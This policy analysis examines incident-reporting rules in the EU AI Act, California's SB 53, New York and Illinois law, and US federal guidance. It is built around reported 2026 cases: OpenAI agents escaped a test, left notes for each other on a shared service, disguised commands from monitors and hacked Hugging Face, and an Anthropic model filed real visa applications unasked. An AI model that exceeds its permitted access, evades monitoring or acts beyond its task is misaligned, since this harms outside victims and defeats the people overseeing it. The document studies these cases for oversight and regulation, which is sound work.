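In the latest known step, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December there was no public sign of a fine or a finding that either company had broken the Act.

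### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

The Hugging Face breach clearly did not cause two of the four outcomes in the Act's definition. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and Hugging Face's service was not irreversibly disrupted. A lawyer could argue that the theft of code and the need to rebuild servers amount to serious harm to property, or that the theft of data breached a law protecting fundamental rights. Both arguments depend on details that are not public, such as whether the internal data identified anyone.

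Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required OpenAI to file its serious incident report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Commission's guidance supports a duty to report, because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) does not help, because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out reports under Article 55.

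The Code, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear whether that deadline applies when a breach causes none of the Act's four outcomes. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so on a strict reading the deadline would not apply. But the Code also requires readers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Given that purpose, it would be odd to exclude an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

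Future incidents may fall outside the rule because the definition depends on harm, which depends partly on the victim's defences and on luck. If Hugging Face had cut the agents off before they took anything, OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been just as serious, but the event would probably have counted only as a near miss.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

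### Models that are not on the market

The Act may not cover the research model that did most of the hacking. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this puts such models outside the Act altogether. Constantin reports that lawyers make the same argument about the models in the recent incidents. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so on this reading Article 55 would not apply to it.

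There are three main replies. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and the Code covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also points to Recital 97, whose exception for models that a company uses only internally does not cover those with systemic risk. And under the Commission's guidelines, a company can count as placing a model on the market without selling it, for instance by using it internally in a process essential to a product it offers others.

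These replies are strongest for a model that a company intends to sell, because the duty to notify the Commission before training ends makes sense only if the Act applies to some models before release. The replies are weaker for a model that stays in the laboratory, because Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition. Recitals can help a court interpret the Act but cannot override its articles.

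The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the Commission another basis for acting against OpenAI. If OpenAI already offered that model in the EU in July, it had duties for the model. The research exemption would then be a weaker defence, especially since the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. OpenAI could still argue that GPT-5.6 Sol did little of the damage.

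If the exemption covers models that companies keep for themselves, the Act has the same gap as OpenBrain's agreement with Britain in *AI 2027*. The Commission is already asking companies how they contain their models during tests, but a company can answer these questions without accepting that the Act covers the tests.

### Cost, capacity and the compute threshold

The full procedure is expensive, especially for a company without a large safety team. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting reply that the chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. The Code also lets smaller companies write less detailed reports, and any company can do less work on a model if it can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. That limits the cost for most of the industry, though not for a small company that trains a frontier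 model.

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, object that regulators describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on carrying it out. They also warn that a single decision by an AI system could break several laws and bring several fines. An error in their paper supports the first complaint. It describes the Code's "trigger points" as compute thresholds set by regulators, but companies choose these points themselves and can base them on time, user access or the stage of development. The researchers reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and still misread the term, so a compliance team could too.

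Others worry that the AI Office cannot check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The random samples in Model Reports, outside evaluators and whistleblowers all help, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But samples of test results cannot reveal a test that the company never ran, and a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports could not have found the Medicare breach independently.

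The fixed compute threshold can miss capable models and cover models that have fallen behind the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not cover the new model. As frontier models improve, more of the models above 10^25 FLOP fall behind them and no longer have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. The threshold also counts only training compute, although using more compute to run a trained model can make it more capable.

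The Commission can designate a capable model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a weak model above it can ask for an exemption. Under the Code, a material increase in a model's abilities from using more compute to run it is a reason to update its Model Report. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, but the Act's text as of July 2026 still had the original figure. Designation relies on the AI Office to notice capable models that nobody has notified it about, and the office will have to watch more developers if such models come to need less compute.

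## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, became the first US state to require frontier developers to report safety incidents. Much of the reasoning behind the law comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

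Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state requires them to disclose how they manage risks, and outside evaluators and whistleblowers help check these disclosures. The disclosures also provide evidence for later rules, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments need reports of adverse events, meaning harms that occur once a model is in use, because even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm. Regulators could then address some of these risks with their existing powers, and lawmakers could see where new powers are necessary. Bommasani and colleagues also expect disclosure in general to help consumers and policymakers make better-informed decisions.

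### What SB 53 requires

The California law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the policy database AGORA). This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the cluster of 10,000 chips that would pass the EU's in 29 days would need about 290 days to pass California's. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spends billions on training but sells little is exempt from most of the law.

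A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The bill sets no particular standards for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers might advise it to promise as little as possible.

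Large developers must also send the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could learn from these summaries about systems like OpenAI's unreleased research model. However, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

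SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute significantly to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

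Developers have to report four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

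The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another appropriate authority. The report to Cal OES only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. The state's public records law does not cover any of these reports, but from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

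The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in the EU. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident appears to face no fine under this law.

SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,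 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice agents leaving each other notes might not qualify. An older state law still protects other employees who report a violation, but it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

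### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Critical safety incidents | Four types | Same definition | Same definition |
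| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audits | None | None | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Can federal rules satisfy some duties? | Yes, if equivalent or stricter | Yes, if equivalent or stricter | Yes, if equivalent or stricter |

The 72-hour deadline gives developers some leeway because of when it starts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor's memo on signing the bill said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that finishes investigating before it notifies anyone, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, could argue that the 72 hours had not begun during its investigation because it had not yet determined that an incident had occurred.

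New York's incident reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office opened an online portal on 10 November, where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Like California, New York exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York's own anonymised annual reports begin in 2028.

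The audit requirement in Illinois is the biggest difference between the three laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first that any state has imposed on large frontier developers. An auditor could find a problem that incident reports never reveal, such as a safety test that a company promised and did not run. New York may also require audits. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors, more power to examine how companies develop models and possible limits on their compute.

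### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

Three of California's four types of incident require actual harm, and the known harm from the Hugging Face breach falls well short. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, so the breach doesn't qualify as theft of weights or loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The breach involved two kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but the known damage is far below $1 billion.

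That leaves deception, which has several elements. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands, which provides some of that evidence. OpenAI says these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read, but the statute doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed. This element therefore looks easier to satisfy now than it did in July.

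The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to make agents deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably meets this element. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

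The hardest element is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and that this breach fell far short of causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Arguably, though, about 700 agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered is evidence of a new danger. The law does not specify how large an increase is material, or compared with what. A developer has to settle that question before it knows whether it must report, although the reports are supposed to help governments answer it.

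California officials concluded that the breach was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Neither specified which requirement the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so the evidence of disguised commands was not yet public.

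Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the state would have learned little new from the report. OpenAI says it connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that date, California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. Under the 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after the announcement. The form also requires far less information than OpenAI had already published.

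### Reports and penalties so far

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell how many incident reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the summary shows no reports, companies may have had no qualifying incidents, or they may have failed to report them.

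Watchdog groups have made two public allegations against OpenAI, both about safety documents rather than incident reports. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI believed it was complying and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, complained in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control.

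Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but no lawsuit seeking a penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions because it would have no systematic way to verify compliance. Both allegations against OpenAI came from outside the government and concerned documents that anyone could see were missing or unclear. An unreported incident inside a company leaves no similar gap in public documents for a watchdog to notice.

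### Scope, detail and triage

The Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting the law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), recommends that California strengthen its network of outside evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer and colleagues also expect three early choices to shape the system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials triage incident information. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so the guide is an insider's account of how to make the approach work rather than an independent test of it.

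Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Only the legislature can adopt these updates, whereas the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold without a new law.

The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why detail in the frameworks matters. OpenAI wrote the rule, disagreed with a watchdog about what it meant, and would have owed a penalty only if OpenAI's reading was wrong. A framework that specified which models needed which tests would be easier to enforce, but it might be out of date within months. A company that had to publish a justification for every material change could respond by writing a vaguer framework.

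Triage matters because Cal OES can receive reports from the public as well as from developers. Suppose it receives 300 complaints about chatbots in the same week as a two-line notice that an agent has disabled its monitoring. Someone has to recognise that the notice is urgent, and SB 53 gives the office no explicit power to demand more than the short description. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to refine what companies report as the technology changes. To keep this manageable, they would accept a brief notice first and a full account once the company has the incident under control.

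They would also require developers to report loss of control and theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt, and to report events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. This would cover many near misses, and it would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not it involved deception.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but a month after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to overhaul the law. CalMatters reported in *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) that the bill would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The breach caused no casualties, so the lower threshold alone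 would not have made it reportable as actual harm. The bill's requirement to disclose loss-of-control incidents of the kind that companies revealed in 2026 matters more here.

### Sharing reports between states

California, New York and Illinois will soon receive confidential reports on the same few companies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that the states share these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan's main concern is risk from models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of a financial regulator. Using the existing platform would also avoid the years it could take to build a new system and pass laws to authorise it.

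The states differ in their legal authority to share reports. New York's regulator may send incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law allows officials to send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which may mean only California's own. This permission does not cover summaries of risks from internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. New York could therefore probably send an incident report to California under current law, but California might be unable to share its documents with New York, especially the summaries, which interest Narayan most.

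Arnold and Llerena object to such restrictions, giving the example of a report on dangerous AI research held by an Illinois state agency. They want the federal government to see this information because states often lack the expertise to judge a national security risk. They also note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements. This provision could already be useful, since the AI Office has a report from OpenAI on the breach and California did not require one.

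Sharing incident reports with more government offices creates more places from which someone could steal a description of a model's weaknesses. A company may also write less if it expects its report to reach several governments. Sharing reports only after investigators have removed details that would help an attacker would reduce both problems, but would also make the reports less useful for a quick response.

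### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, argue that AI models cross state lines as soon as companies release them, so developers should follow one set of rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that even similar state laws create friction and pull the country away from a national approach. Some supporters also want stronger rules than states can provide. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that regulation belongs at the federal level and called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning.

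The complaint about fragmentation dates from January 2026 and is less applicable now. New York has since brought its law closer to California's, and all three states now use the same definition of an incident. A company can comply with all three laws by reporting within 72 hours. The differences could grow again if New York adopts its own audits and California passes AB 1.

President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 is meant to discourage state AI laws. Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York’s Rewrite* describes a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, a Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws, and possible limits on some federal broadband money for states that keep such laws. But the order does not itself override any state law, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. That would take further action by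 an agency or a court, or an act of Congress, where members have put forward at least two proposals.

The first, the FRONTIER Act, would replace some state rules with federal ones. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it would require incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit. Because the bill counts spending, it would cover some companies that earn too little to be large developers in California. It would pre-empt state law in only three areas and leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

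The Great American AI Act would go further and, for three years after enactment, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bipartisan text was still a discussion draft in December and had not been formally introduced. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

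All three states let a developer meet some state duties by complying with federal standards that are equivalent or stricter, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California, a company that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53. The states can therefore argue that Congress could spare companies duplicate work by passing a standard at least as strict as theirs, without abolishing their laws.

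OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* endorses a version of this, in which matching state laws create a national standard in practice, and warns that the laws could become a patchwork if states keep adding provisions. That position suits a company that already has to comply with the existing laws and would rather not face stricter ones, but it also weakens the claim that state rules are unworkable. The argument for pre-emption would be stronger if a federal reporting system were ready to take over. If Congress blocked the state laws before then, the United States could lose its only mandatory channel designed for reporting frontier model incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic damage.

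## The White House accord, federal guidance and outside assessors

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires an AI company to tell anyone that its agents have broken out of a test. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the six.

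On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In federal documents since then, "SI" means AI of any kind, including products already on sale. This is easy to misread, because in forecasts such as *AI 2027* superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from NIST, the federal standards agency, uses the new term for a workshop held in May, before the order.

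### What the six companies promised

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
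- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord's structure resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee that oversees them. But US law requires listed companies to have an external audit, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord has no deadlines or penalties and names no enforcer. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

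Interpretations differed on how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, which is consistent with either view.

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the four layers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue. An internal checking team might have stopped the test if it had the authority. A board committee that meets a few times a year would probably have heard too late, and is more useful for slower problems. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began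 hacking outside systems. An auditor who saw those warnings could have taken them to the board without going through those executives.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the others are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine a company on its own.

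The Force made its first demand within days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's website. The Force then told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its statement named no penalty for companies that do not report and no way to enforce the demand.

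The Force adopted its charter on 15 October at its first formal meeting. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for it to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They assigned Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

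A month later the system was still under discussion. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters account of a meeting on 12 November, where Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information. The members discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule, and Reuters gave no date for a decision. Until they adopt one, a company that wants to obey the October demand has to decide for itself which events are serious enough to report and what "immediately" means.

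The administration does have some leverage. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatens to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that do not work with the government. Restricting foreign sales of a model would hurt its developer badly, but the step is so drastic that a company might reasonably doubt the government would take it over one late report.

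The Justice Department offered a milder incentive on 3 December. Under its guidance on corporate use of AI, prosecutors may give a company credit for detecting a problem in time to fix it and for reporting itself (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). This matters only to companies that fear prosecution, and few AI developers have much reason to fear it after a breakout. Under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. The main federal law against hacking also requires proof of intent, as Fischer and Presta explain, and it is hard to attribute intent when nobody ordered the attack. A developer that knew its agents kept escaping and chose not to investigate would be at greater risk of prosecution, because prosecutors will consider wilful blindness.

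It is unclear whether companies will get legal protection for what they report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's website, reports that the Force urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. In Reuters' narrower and more credible account, members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but created no new protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects companies from liability for some kinds of sharing about cyber threats, is due to expire on 11 December.

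### What counts as a control incident

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with the most precise federal definitions so far of control incidents and near misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

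The visa applications fit the first definition well. When the practice form failed to load, Anthropic's model submitted the real one. Nobody had instructed it to do so, and the submission broke an obvious, if perhaps unstated, limit on the task. The applications did no damage, but the definition does not require any. If a network filter had blocked the model from reaching the real form, the same attempt would have been a near miss.

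If a stranger had instead planted hidden text on a web page instructing the model to file real applications, that would have been a prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into material an AI system reads. The agencies would not treat the model's actions as the primary cause, because an adversary directed them. A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. Hoefer considers the distinction important because the two kinds of event can produce similar headlines. They also need different fixes, because a developer can respond to prompt injection by filtering what its agents read, but that would not stop an agent that oversteps without outside prompting.

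When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. But many of those agents were acting on assignments from other agents, and the definition does not specify whether that makes their actions "instructed". It probably does not, since the other agents were neither OpenAI's staff nor outside attackers, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that it does.

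The word "significant" leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Correcting the mistake in May could have prevented the 19 in August, but a busy safety team might well have closed the case because a single incomplete form looks trivial. The agencies recommend severity scores for control incidents but list their development as future work.

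A workable score will matter if there are many reports, because nobody in Michael's future office could read thousands of full accounts closely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer.

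This definition is far broader than the ones in state law. It covers even the agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service, which harmed nobody outside the company, whereas California decided that even the later attack on Hugging Face did not meet its threshold. The state definitions carry penalties, but no company has to use the broader one.

### What the agencies ask developers to do

The guidance contains ten practices in five stages. Several address failures that had already happened by the time it came out.

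| Stage | What developers should do | A failure from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, use infrastructure once and then discard it, and limit how agents communicate | OpenAI's agents turned a shared service into a message board |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and secure the monitors | Some agents disguised their commands |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence, and shut down unwanted activity | OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert |
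| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and agents were online again the next day |
| Report | Contact affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened |

The agencies tell developers to design security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in it. For example, a developer should block all network access except to a short list of approved addresses, and send any permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. It should look for places where agents could leave notes for one another, and especially for any route by which an agent could copy model weights. It should also give outsiders a way to report an incident. This helps only if the victim knows whom to contact, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents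 it was fighting.

According to Hoefer, developers should keep logs that agents cannot alter unnoticed. After an incident, they should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report on the lessons. Finding the root cause from logs alone is difficult because an intact log shows which commands an agent ran, but not why. METR's account of the agents' motives depended on their written reasoning.

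Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the relevant risks. The briefing matters more than the executives' approval, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet know about the message board when the company restarted its tests in July.

The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers now do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Hiring more staff would not be enough. A more realistic approach is to use AI to sort the data, have people check random samples, and rely on simple technical barriers, such as a disconnected network, that work whether or not anyone is watching.

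### Outside assessors

Two signatories had the accord's third layer in place within about two months. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

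Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The company's permission | The company's permission | Law |
| Extent of access | Like an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor | Whatever the regulator needs to examine the bank |
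| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Findings normally stay confidential |
| Redaction | Narrow | Confidential information | Does not arise |
| Power to order changes | None | None | The examiner's agency can order them |

The comparison holds for daily access. In August, METR had only six days at OpenAI and a fixed list of questions. Someone who works inside a company for months can notice problems nobody thought to ask about, such as a team that has stopped reading its alerts. An employee's access may still be limited, since most employees cannot see everything.

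The comparison between METR and bank examiners is much weaker when it comes to power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and it has to take their findings seriously because a regulator stands behind them. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Doing so would damage its reputation, particularly if METR explained publicly what had happened, but Anthropic might accept that damage in the situation where an outside assessor matters most.

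METR can publish its findings, which gives it an advantage over a bank examiner. Even strong legal powers do not guarantee action. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. If the supervisors' findings had been public, depositors and investors could have reacted earlier, although publication might also have started the bank run sooner. An AI company has no depositors who could start a run, so the case for publishing is stronger, except for details that would help an attacker.

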